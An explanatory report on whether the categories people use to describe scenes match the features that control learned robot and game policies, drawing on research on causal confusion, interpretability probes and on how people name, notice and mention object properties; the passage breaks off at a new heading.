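# Do the categories people use to describe scenes match the features that control learned policies?

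## What does it mean to say that human categories miss what a policy uses?

A policy is the function that turns an agent's observations into actions. In many robots, driving systems and game-playing programs, a computer fits this function to examples, so no engineer chooses which properties of a scene the actions will depend on. The people who use and supervise these systems still describe scenes in everyday terms, such as "the mug", "the basket" or "the red one", which may not pick out the properties that control the behaviour.

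In an invented example, a household robot learns to clear mugs from a kitchen counter from demonstrations in which the mug always stands at the left end. As a result, it fumbles any mug at the right end, whatever its colour. Its owner keeps a white mug at the left end and a red mug at the right. After a week of seeing the robot lift the white mug and drop the red one, the owner concludes that it has trouble with red. The robot does consistently drop the red mug, but because of the mug's position rather than its colour.

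The robot learned by imitation. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, engineers record what an expert observed and did at each moment, then fit a function that predicts the action from the observation. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model trained on images and text. They take in camera images and a written instruction, and output movements.

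Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it encounters in use, such as a mug at the end of the counter that training didn't cover. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that shift also arises in a kitchen where nobody has moved anything, because the expert's actions lead from one situation to the next in training, while the policy's own actions do so in use.

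Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and for a component inside the model that encodes such a property. The terms "input feature" and "internal feature" distinguish the two. A concept is broader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and say it need not have a natural human description. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The human category vocabulary is a much smaller set, made up of the words that come readily to the owner in the kitchen when something goes wrong.

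### The test for a driving feature

Split everything the policy observes into the feature in question, z, and all the rest, w. Write π(· | z, w) for the policy's distribution over actions, meaning the probability it gives to each possible action in that situation. Then z drives π if, for some w and some pair of values z and z′,

π(· | z, w) ≠ π(· | z′, w).

In words, changing z alone changes the distribution over actions. For an internal feature, z is a value inside the network that the experimenter overwrites. The inequality does not specify the size of the effect. It also has to hold for only one setting of w, so a feature can affect a policy in one kitchen and have no effect in another.

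*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar definition, in which a policy "responds" to a variable if some intervention that sets the variable changes the decision, with all background chance held the same. This definition doesn't require that the variable change alone, so its effects may change too. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades partly from the high school they attended, and race affects which school that is. Setting race to another value changes the school and, through it, the prediction, so the policy responds to race. If the school is held fixed, changing race no longer changes the prediction. The same choice arises when testing a policy by moving a mug in a kitchen scene. The mug's shadow would normally move with it, so a careful tester states whether the shadow moves too.

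Changing only one thing can be hard. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, borrow the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that unintentionally changes other relevant parts of the system. An owner who swaps the red mug for a white one may also change the weight and the glaze.

### Why correlation is not enough

The mug case has four possible combinations, and the owner has seen two of them.

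| Colour | Position | Seen during the week? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Left | Yes | Lifts |
| Red | Right | Yes | Drops |
| White | Right | No | Drops |
| Red | Left | No | Lifts |

Colour perfectly predicts the outcome in the week's data, since the robot always drops the red mug and never drops the white one. Position predicts it just as well, and more weeks of the same arrangement would never separate the two, but testing new combinations of colour and position does. The robot still lifts the left-hand mug when it is painted red, and it drops the white mug when it is moved to the right, so the outcome depends on position, not colour.

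Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how strongly two factors are associated in data of this kind. They model a training set as an equal mixture of two batches that share no value of either factor, with the factors independent inside each batch. The normalised mutual information between the factors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each determines the other, then equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the summed entropy, or variety in bits, of both factors in both batches. With one colour and one place per batch, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If white and grey mugs appear equally often on the left, and red and blue ones equally often on the right, C rises to 2 and the measure falls to two thirds. Each colour still determines its place, so variety within a batch weakens the association, but removing it requires colours that appear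 on both sides.

The same group set up the four combinations on a physical robot arm. They further trained π0, a VLA, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the arm carried out the first. Its success rate on the swapped pairings was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the rate to 0.75.

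Ordinary testing can hide the problem. De Haan and colleagues describe a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the expert's braking very well even though braking causes the light to come on. In their experiment with the video game Pong, they printed the previous action on the screen as a number. The policy that saw the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than a policy that didn't, but it played worse. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that no fix for one instance has yet proved to work on another, except asking the expert again during use, which is burdensome.

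Correlation misleads inside a network as well. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property off a model's internal activity. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simple network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get its output. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first internal value, even though changing that value has no effect on the output. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only as a source of hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

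How much an intervention proves depends on the claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims to language models. Observation can show that two things occur together. Setting one of them and watching the other shows an effect under the conditions of the test. Testing a claim about a single past event, such as that Tuesday's mug would have survived at the left end, requires repeating Tuesday's events with one thing changed. An engineer with a simulator can often do that. An owner who asks "why did it drop the mug?" is usually asking about that particular morning, but can only set up a similar one.

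### Reading and setting internal features

Single numbers inside a policy seldom have a meaning a person could name, because each one mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the policy's internal activity in simpler terms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) writes the SAE's reconstruction of an activity vector as b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, a fixed offset b plus a sum of learned directions uᵢ, each with a strength αᵢ. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total strength, so most strengths are zero at any moment. Human concepts play no part in the fitting. A person or a program names a direction afterwards, based on what the inputs that activate it have in common. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the decomposition approximate and treats the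 relation between such features and human concepts as an open question.

Steering tests whether a feature's name is related to the model's behaviour. The experimenter sets the feature to a chosen value while the model runs. If the feature is named "arm going down next", the arm should descend. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also set random features at equal strength. Even if the arm moves as predicted, the name may be wrong. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a robot policy that puts a soup tin on the floor after someone moves the basket five centimetres. They observe that an object and its place in training vary together in every learned feature, so a feature that sends the arm to the basket may equally represent the spot where the basket used to stand.

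### How a vocabulary can miss

A vocabulary can fail in several ways to capture a feature that controls a policy. People can also make the opposite error and name something that has no effect on the policy. The headings below are this report's own, and one failure can fall under two of them.

Sometimes people have no word for a feature that a policy uses. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it reflects a general pattern for which people still have no concept. People may still be able to learn a concept they have no word for, since researchers have taught four top chess grandmasters concepts drawn from the program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description might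 express anything, but answer that a paragraph is more cumbersome than a word and combines badly with other words. A long description is even less help to an owner with a broken mug, who will use the first words that come to mind. It is less clear how common features without words are. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and Barez and colleagues describe the study of concepts that do not map neatly onto human categories as underexplored.

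A word can also be too broad or too specific to describe what a policy uses. If the robot's grip fails whenever the mug is more than four centimetres from its training position, "on the left" is too broad to locate the fault, and "my red breakfast mug" is too specific if the grip fails there with every mug. Everyday words fall in a middle range of specificity because people need to reuse them. Hewitt and colleagues remark that nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around a table, and that only a few successful words are as general as "thing". Psychologists have studied which level of specificity people choose when they name objects, but there is no reason to expect a policy's features to match that level.

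Other features are shared by some members of several categories. Suppose the robot drops any object that reflects the ceiling lamp into its camera, such as a glazed mug, a steel ladle or a wet plate, but never a matt mug. The description "it drops mugs" then wrongly includes matt mugs and omits the ladle and the plate. Freiesleben discusses a possible example inside a network, a unit in an image classifier. Researchers generated pictures that activate the unit most strongly, and these suggest cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He warns that people see what they expect in such pictures, and that the pictures give no information about the unit's role in the classification.

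People may also know the word for a feature but not think to mention it. Someone watching a robot arm from across the room, for example, has little reason to suspect that the camera's viewpoint matters. Atrey and colleagues found a clearer example in Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. Few people would mention the displayed score when explaining how they get through a maze, but when the researchers froze it, made it count down or replaced it at intervals, the trained agent earned less reward, to differing degrees.

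The reverse error is to name something that has no effect, as the owner did with red. This error is easy to make because the named thing is present and often correlated with the behavior. In the game Breakout, a ball knocks out bricks, and a well-known explanation is that trained agents aim for a tunnel through the wall. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlight the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was still there, but the highlighting weakened or strengthened depending on its location. They measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball, so the experiment weakens the evidence for the tunnel explanation but doesn't refute it. They also found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps across 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence.

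Removing a named component is a more direct check, but a small drop in performance is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that erasing properties such as parts of speech from a language model's internal activity did not necessarily reduce performance on the original task much, even where probes had read the property well. Freiesleben cites similar results for image networks, where removing a single unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. A small drop may mean that the named unit does nothing, or that other parts of the network carry the same information, as in the classifier where researchers could link up to 37 units to "airplane".

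### What depends on the words

People mostly use words to correct, audit or explain a policy. Suppose the owner reports trouble with red mugs, and a technician records fifty new demonstrations with a red mug at the usual training spot on the left. These demonstrations cover a combination the policy already handled, so it keeps dropping mugs at the right end. An auditor who varied the object's colour, size and type but not its position would pass the same robot. This outcome is a prediction, because user studies have measured parts of the chain from a person's categories to a failed correction, but no known experiment has followed all of it.

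Even an observer who describes an event correctly may not be able to explain it. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a gripper closes short of a bowl. The policy either had the bowl's position wrong or triggered the grip too early. An observer can't tell which by watching, and the two faults need different repairs.

Designers of systems that take advice have partly anticipated this problem. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) proposes that people and AI systems communicate through shared symbols, and expects that the shared vocabulary will at times lack relevant concepts, which the person and system must then work out together. A robot can also lack a concept that the person has. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) defines misalignment as a robot's learned representation failing to capture the person's. For example,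 a robot carrying coffee may encode how efficiently it moves but not the tilt of the mug. "Keep it upright" then accurately describes what the person wants, but the policy has no feature for the correction to act on.

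## At what level of detail do people name the things they see?

People can call the same object crockery, a mug or an espresso mug. Psychologists call these levels, from broadest to narrowest, superordinate, basic and subordinate. English speakers asked only to name a picture of an ordinary object almost always use the basic level.

The classic evidence comes from twelve experiments that Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) reported in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They drew up nine taxonomies: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each had one superordinate name (such as "furniture"), three names at the level the researchers expected to be basic ("table", "lamp" and "chair"), and two subordinate names under each of those ("kitchen chair" and "living room chair" under "chair"), for 90 names in all.

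In the naming study, 90 students wrote a name under each colour picture in a packet. Of the 1,618 names they gave, 1,595 were basic, 14 were subordinate and one was superordinate. In some packets, no two pictures came from the same taxonomy, so "furniture" would have been enough to identify the chair. Other packets held all 54 pictures, including both kinds of chair, so only a subordinate name could distinguish them. The names barely changed, and 530 of the 540 in the full packets were still basic. However, the instructions asked students to name the object, not to help someone else find the picture.

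The students knew the other names too. When 40 more students had to judge or match the alternatives, they made no mistakes with the superordinate names, and none with 32 of the 36 subordinate names outside the plant and animal groups. People also didn't simply pick the most common word. In nine of the 15 cases where the researchers could compare word frequencies, the superordinate word was more frequent, yet students still wrote the basic name. On this evidence, if the robot's owner is asked what fell, they will probably say "a mug" even with two different mugs on the counter.

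### What the members of a basic category share

To find out what is special about this level, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list attributes of the named objects. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using the objects. A movement counted if at least four students described the same body part making it at the same point in the same activity. The table shows the counts for five of the taxonomies, averaged over the names at each level.

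| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: basic | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: basic | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Fish | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 17 | 13.0 | 17.0 |

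In the first four rows, most of the gain in shared attributes comes between the superordinate and basic levels. Going from "furniture" to "chair" adds about six, and going from "chair" to "kitchen chair" or "living room chair" adds about one. Seven judges then checked whether each attribute was true of the whole category, and the researchers changed a list only when all seven agreed. After these changes, "furniture" had no shared attributes left, while its basic-level names had an average of 7.0.

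The kind of attribute also changes. At the superordinate level, seven in ten attributes were general functions, such as "make things" for tools. Basic names added parts, such as the legs, seat and back of a chair. Subordinate names added almost all adjectives, such as "large" and "soft" for living room chairs and "blue" for Levis. A person who wants to be more precise than "mug" therefore has plenty of words for colour, size and texture. None of these lists includes an object's position, which is what matters to the robot in the kitchen. Position could hardly have appeared, because students were describing kinds of object rather than particular objects in a place.

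The movement counts change even less below the basic level, where the differences were not statistically significant. People sit down on a kitchen chair in much the same way as on any other chair. Since these descriptions came from imagination, the researchers also had a class watch four people sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail. The class reported nearly the same movements, plus a few finer details. If mugs follow this pattern, people learn from experience that they can handle every mug the same way, and an owner who sees a robot lift the white mug has good reason to expect it to lift the red one. This extension to robots is an inference, since nobody in the study made predictions about a machine.

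Rosch and colleagues also compared the shapes of objects, a check that did not depend on words. They traced the outlines of 64 photographed objects, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and measured how much pairs overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic category overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category. Objects from the same subordinate category overlapped more still, but the increase was smaller. The researchers then drew outlines halfway between two objects. Students gave the correct basic name to 78 per cent of the outlines that averaged two members of one basic category, such as two chairs. When an outline averaged two different kinds of furniture and neither was recognisable in it, students did no better than chance at placing it in the right superordinate category.

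A listener can use this common shape when looking for an object. In another experiment, students had a fifth of a second to find one in a partly masked picture. They chose the correct side 81 per cent of the time without a hint, 90 per cent after hearing the object's basic name and 88 per cent after hearing its subordinate name. The superordinate name did not help, and students who heard it chose correctly 69 per cent of the time.

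The fish row in the table is an exception. Anthropologists who study how communities name plants and animals had placed the basic level at names such as "maple" and "trout", and Rosch and colleagues designed their taxonomies to match. But for the students, "tree", "fish" and "bird" had nearly as many attributes as the more specific names, and the students also wrote these broader words under the pictures. Rosch and colleagues suggest that people in cities know too little about trees to use the finer level, which would make the basic level depend partly on the speaker's knowledge. They still expected a limit, because past some point more knowledge would not add enough new attributes to separate finer categories.

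### From cue validity to category utility

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level through cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, written P(c | f). Wings are a good cue for "bird" because few other things have them. The researchers proposed that the sum of the cue validities of a category's features is highest at the basic level. The sum is lower for "furniture" than for "chair" because pieces of furniture have few features in common, and it is lower for "kitchen chair" because most features of a kitchen chair also belong to other chairs and so are poor cues.

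The psychologist Gregory Murphy found a flaw in cue validity, which Corter and Gluck (1992) recount in *Explaining Basic Categories*. Every bird is an animal, so an object with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. The same holds for any feature and any pair of nested categories, so cue validity can never favour a basic category over the one above it. Rosch and colleagues had already noticed this problem and replied in a footnote that their total is not a probability and can exceed 1. The obvious alternative is the probability of a feature given the category, P(f | c), but it tends to favour the narrowest category, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

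Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure that balances the two. They call it category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) [Σ P(f | c)² − Σ P(f)²]

Both sums run over all features. The squares come from a guessing game. Suppose a share p of objects have a feature, and a player who knows this guesses with probability p that an object has it. The guess is independent of whether the object has the feature, so the player correctly guesses that it is present with probability p × p. The second sum is therefore the expected number of features the player correctly guesses are present when they know nothing about the object. The first sum is the expected number when the player is told the object's category, and P(c) is the share of objects in that category.

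Corter and Gluck tested the formula on attribute lists from Rosch's taxonomies. Their fruit table has 25 features and six varieties, two each of apples, peaches and grapes. They treat the varieties as equally common, so P(c) is 1/3 for "apple" and 1/6 for "Delicious apple". A player who knows only that the object is a fruit can expect 5.69 successes.

Both apples have nine of the features, and only the Delicious apple has another four. After hearing "apple", the player always gets the nine right and gets each of the four right a quarter of the time, which gives 9 + 4 × 0.25 = 10 successes. The utility of "apple" is then 1/3 × (10 − 5.69) = 1.44.

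| The player hears | How often the name applies | Expected successes | Gain over "fruit" | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fruit" | 1 | 5.69 | 0 | 0 |
| "Apple" | 1/3 | 10.00 | 4.31 | 1.44 |
| "Delicious apple" | 1/6 | 13.00 | 7.31 | 1.22 |
| "Macintosh apple" | 1/6 | 9.00 | 3.31 | 0.55 |

"Delicious apple" gives the player more information than "apple", but it applies half as often. "Macintosh apple" scores below "apple" before any weighting because players score only by correctly guessing that a feature is present, and the Macintosh has fewer features to guess. Average utility across the whole table is 1.13 for basic names and 0.69 for subordinate names. In all nine cases from fruit, furniture and musical instruments, the basic category scored higher than the categories above and below it.

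"Fruit" scores zero in the table because everything in the table is a fruit, and Corter and Gluck recognised that this might make their measure look better than it is. When they added a second, invented superordinate category that shared no features with the first, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple". When the two superordinates shared two features, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again. So the most useful name depends on what else is present, and the word "mug" has no utility in a cupboard that holds only mugs.

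Experiments with invented categories give stronger support, because experimenters can control which features the objects share. In a study that Corter and Gluck re-analysed, Hoffmann and Ziessler taught three groups of people made-up names for the same kind of schematic drawings. Rearranging the shared features moved the level that people recognised fastest to the top, middle or bottom of the hierarchy. Category utility predicted the right level each time, with one tie, whereas Gluck and Corter found that cue validity always predicted the top. The pattern of shared features is evidently enough to produce a basic level, even when the names are new to people.

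Category utility also shows why a good everyday word can be a poor description of a fault. A word scores well if it predicts many properties, but a failure may depend on only one. "Mug" is a useful word in a kitchen because it predicts a handle, a hollow shape and a hot drink, whether or not any of those affects the robot's grip. The measure also gives every feature equal weight, and Corter and Gluck list among its limitations that it ignores how prominent features are and how they correlate.

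### Why people are quickest at the basic level

People also recognise objects fastest at the basic level. In another experiment by Rosch and colleagues, students heard a name and then confirmed that a picture matched it. They took 535 milliseconds on average with a basic name, 591 with a superordinate name and 659 with a subordinate one. The researchers concluded that people first see an object as a chair, and work out afterwards that it is furniture or a kitchen chair.

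Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn argued in 1984 that memory has a usual entry point, and that moving from there to another level takes extra time. The differentiation account, which Murphy and others developed, doesn't require a special entry point. "Dog" matches many features of a pictured Labrador and is easy to tell apart from similar categories, whereas "animal" matches few features and "Labrador" is easily confused with other breeds. Tversky and Hemenway emphasized parts. They found that people list many parts for basic categories and few for general ones, and that subordinate categories mostly share their parts and differ in other ways. This fits the adjectives in Rosch's lists, and it suggests that most people will see two mugs with the same parts as the same kind of thing.

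A newer account does not use fixed levels. Van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023), in *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, measured how much people experience two concepts, such as "animal" and "dog", through the same senses and parts of the body. In four preregistered experiments, this overlap predicted the speed and accuracy of people's answers at least as well as the three levels did. The levels may therefore be a convenient summary of something more gradual.

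Researchers also dispute whether the basic level comes first in perception. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, reproduced the usual basic-level advantage but also found conditions that reverse it. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, describe the reversal in both healthy people and patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. Macé and colleagues (2009) reported that people detect an animal in a picture at least as fast as they detect a dog or a bird. Using brain recordings, Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) found that early visual areas distinguish objects best at the subordinate level, mostly because objects in these narrow categories look alike in simple ways, and that this advantage over the basic level shrinks in later areas.

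These results count against the idea that the brain always identifies an object as a chair before placing it in a broader or narrower category. They are much weaker evidence against the naming results, because Rosch's students had time to choose any word they knew and still wrote "chair". The naming results are the ones that matter for predicting what a robot's owner will say.

### When people choose another level

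People reliably call some objects by a more specific name. Most people call a robin a bird, but they call a penguin a penguin. Jolicoeur and colleagues introduced the term "entry level" for the level at which people first identify a particular object. This is the basic level for typical members of a category and often a more specific level for unusual ones. D'Lauro, Tanaka and Curran (2008), in *The preferred level of face categorization depends on discriminability*, list unusual objects, faces and objects of expertise as the notable exceptions to the basic-level advantage. The differentiation account can explain the penguin example, because penguins differ so much from other birds that few other specific names could fit them.

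Rosch and colleagues expected such exceptions and gave the example of the bean bag chair, which has a different shape from other chairs and which people sit in using different movements. A tall steel travel mug could be a similar exception. An owner who reports that the robot drops "mugs" may not be thinking of the travel mug. If the robot drops that too, the report would make the fault look narrower than it is.

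Naming is also less uniform in photographs of ordinary scenes than in Rosch's packets. *Quantifying informativeness of names in visual space* (Gualdoni, Kemp and colleagues, 2023) used ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 images in which people gave the first name that came to mind for a marked object, with about 31 answers per object. For one baseball player, ten people wrote "man", ten "batter", five "baseball player", five "player" and three "person". Part of the difference arises because Rosch and colleagues kept only objects for which five judges agreed on one superordinate and on at least two subordinates, so their near-perfect agreement applies to things that fit neatly into a taxonomy. "Man" describes what kind of person is in the picture and "batter" describes what he is doing, so the two names do not lie on a single scale from general to specific. Two observers of the same robot could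 differ in the same way.

Gualdoni and colleagues also measured how informative each name is to a listener. In their model, a speaker names an object they have in mind, and the listener pictures the range of objects that people call by that name. The closer the listener's picture is to the speaker's, the more informative the name. They used a computer vision model to measure how similar objects are. In 118 pairs such as "jeep" and "car", the measure identified the more general word 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a rule based on word frequency. The measure is less reliable for words that cover things that look different. Among names for people, "pitcher" scores as one of the least informative because participants used it for both baseball players and water jugs.

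## Which properties of a scene do people notice and mention?

A noun such as "mug" leaves out the object's colour, size and material, where it stands, and how the light falls on it. Any of these could control a policy. An owner describing a dropped mug will mention one of them only if they notice it, have a word for it and choose to say it. Psychologists have mostly studied these steps in separate experiments.

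### Noticing

In the flicker task, a picture and an altered copy alternate on a screen until the viewer spots the difference. If one directly replaces the other, the altered part seems to jump, and people find it easily. A brief blank screen between the two hides the jump, so people have to search. *Emotion has no impact on attention in a change detection flicker task* reports that they need up to 20 seconds on average. Psychologists call this difficulty change blindness.

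Rensink, O'Regan and Clark ran the best-known version in 1997. *Automatic change detection*, which uses pictures from their set of 48, describes how they sorted the changes. Five people gave a short description of each picture. An object or area counted as central if at least three of them mentioned it, and as marginal if none did. Each change altered a colour, moved an object or removed one. Other people noticed changes sooner when they affected the things mentioned in the descriptions, even though the marginal changes covered a somewhat larger area on average. In a picture of the kitchen, the mug is probably central and the angle of the lamp is probably marginal.

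People also miss things in plain view while they attend to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 171 people monitored security-camera footage in which something unexpected happened. On a questionnaire afterwards, 66 per cent did not report the event. The figure was 55 per cent when the event was relevant to their monitoring task and 79 per cent when it was irrelevant. Experienced operators did not report it about as often as novices. Some of the 66 per cent may have seen the event and forgotten it before they answered the questionnaire.

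Whether people notice an unexpected event also depends on its content. Ding, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed*, confirmed that people notice an unexpected drawing of a face more often when it is upright than when it is upside down or scrambled.

These rates apply to people who expect nothing unusual. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* points out that people with reason to expect something unusual will reserve some attention for it, so testing them no longer measures inattention. An owner making breakfast who sees the robot drop its first mug is in much the same position as the people watching the footage. By the tenth mug, the owner is looking for a cause, so the flicker task is the closer comparison.

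### Having a word

Nameability depends on how far people agree on a name. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, measured it with Simpson's diversity index, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same word:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of people who gave the i-th name. If six people out of ten call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", D is 0.47. If the other four each choose a different word instead, D falls to 0.33, although the share who said "red" is the same.

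The researchers took their colours from an online survey with almost three million answers. About 80 per cent of the answers for one shade were "blue", while the most common answer for a yellowish shade was "mustard", at 7 per cent. Fifty people then learned to sort circles, each made up of three coloured slices, into box A or box B. One slice always indicated the right box, and the other two did so less reliably. Participants had 24 trials and found out after each one whether they were right. Half of them saw only colours that are easy to name, and the other half only colours that are hard to name. The table shows the share of correct answers in this experiment and in four of the six that followed.

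| What people sorted | Easy to name | Hard to name |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 84.0% | 67.7% |
| Colours, with a different deciding pair (red and brown) in the easy set | 82.7% | 75.0% |
| Colours matched for how quickly people tell them apart | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| Irregular shapes matched in the same way | 81.5% | 66.3% |
| The same picture-like shapes, upright or rotated | 72.2% | 64.4% |

The third row shows a 12-point gap in learning that is not explained by colours with common names looking more different from one another. In a separate test, people took 528 milliseconds on average to tell colours apart in either set. The comparison in the fifth row is stricter because both groups saw the same shapes, upright for one group and rotated for the other. An upright shape might look like a duck or a camel, while the rotated version looked like nothing in particular. The gap shrank to about eight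 points. Rotation does not rule out every other explanation, since people also have more experience of upright ducks.

Zettersten and Lupyan think a name makes it easier to form a hypothesis. A learner can quickly try out "it is about redness", whereas "it is about that pinkish-purplish color" takes more effort to frame and remember. In the first two experiments, 18 of the 100 participants still got more than a quarter of their answers wrong in the last block of trials, and 16 of those 18 had the hard-to-name colours. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) found the effect again in 90 adults, and a smaller one in 97 children aged four to six. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the hard-to-name colours.

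Working out why a robot fails is a similar task, because the owner has to find what separates its successes from its failures. If the result carries over, an owner will think of "it's the red ones" well before a hypothesis about how glazed surfaces reflect the lamp. The result doesn't explain why an owner would overlook position, though, since "left" is as ordinary a word as "red".

### Choosing to say it

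To see which properties people mention, researchers show a speaker several objects, mark one, and ask for a description that lets a listener pick it out. Speakers sometimes include properties that the listener doesn't need. If a small blue pin lies among larger pins, for example, "the small pin" is enough. In an experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, speakers added the colour in 79 per cent of cases where size was enough, but added the size in only 7 per cent of cases where colour was enough.

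Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, explain the difference by how reliably a word picks out an object. People may disagree about whether a pin counts as small, but rarely about whether it is blue. Their model gives each word a value between 0 and 1 for how well it fits each object. In one example, a size word has a value of 0.8 for an object it describes and 0.2 for one it doesn't, while a colour word has values of 0.99 and 0.01. When two words are used together, the model multiplies their values. The listener chooses each object with a probability equal to its value divided by the sum of the values for all the objects.

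Take a counter with two mugs, one small and red, the other big and white. The speaker wants the small red one.

| The speaker says | Value for small red mug | Value for big white mug | Chance the listener picks the right mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| "red" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "small red" | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 | 0.792 / 0.794 = 0.997 |

Adding "red" to "small" raises the listener's chance of picking the right mug by almost 20 percentage points, while adding "small" to "red" raises it by less than one. If both mugs were red, "red" wouldn't help, because it would fit both equally well.

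The speaker in the model chooses words with a probability proportional to the listener's chance of success raised to a power β, reduced by any penalty for saying them. With a high β, the speaker responds strongly to small differences. In Degen and colleagues' example, the target is a small blue pin, and the others are a big blue pin and a big red pin. The rule above gives the listener a chance of 0.67 after "small" and 0.80 after "small blue". Degen and colleagues print 0.48 and 0.50, which one gets by raising e to the power of each value before dividing. With their figures and a β of 30, the speaker says "small blue" 79 per cent of the time.

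The researchers picked 0.8 and 0.99 to produce that match with the human rate, so it isn't evidence for the model. Their own experiment is a better test. Pairs of people played the game online, and the researchers analysed 2,076 descriptions. Speakers again added colour far more often than size, especially when more of the other objects had a different colour. After the researchers fitted the model's five parameters, its predictions correlated with the observed proportions at 0.99. The fitted reliability was 0.88 for colour and 0.79 for size, and the fitted penalty for extra words was close to zero.

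People also tend to mention unusual properties. When there is only one banana, speakers hardly ever say "the yellow banana" but almost always say "the blue banana". Degen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the word "banana" fits a blue banana less well than a yellow one, so adding the colour helps the listener more.

People mention an object's material less often than its colour. In *Perceptual Difficulty Differences Predict Asymmetry in Redundant Modification*, Kursat and Degen (2021) found that people were slower and less accurate at judging the material of pictured objects than their colour. They then ran a reference game using the materials that were hardest to judge and the colours that were easiest. The odds that a speaker would mention colour unnecessarily were about ten times the odds for material. Some speakers avoided mentioning material even when it was all they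 needed, saying "shiny blue table" when "metal table" would have been enough.

Reliability may not fully explain which properties people mention. In *Perceptual Discriminability Drives Overinformative Reference, But Colour Information is Special*, Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica (2025) adjusted colours and materials for each participant until both were equally easy to tell apart. Participants watched baseball bats fall and heard from the impact whether each was wood or metal. They added an unneeded property more often when it was clear and the needed one was hard to make out, as the reliability account predicts. But the odds of adding colour were still about four times the odds of adding material. Speakers may mention colour out of habit because it has served them well in the past. Alternatively, they may prefer to mention what they see over what they hear, which this design can't rule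 out. In *The social basis of referential communication*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2022) offer a related account in which speakers choose words that help the listener find the object as the sentence unfolds.

### Position and shape

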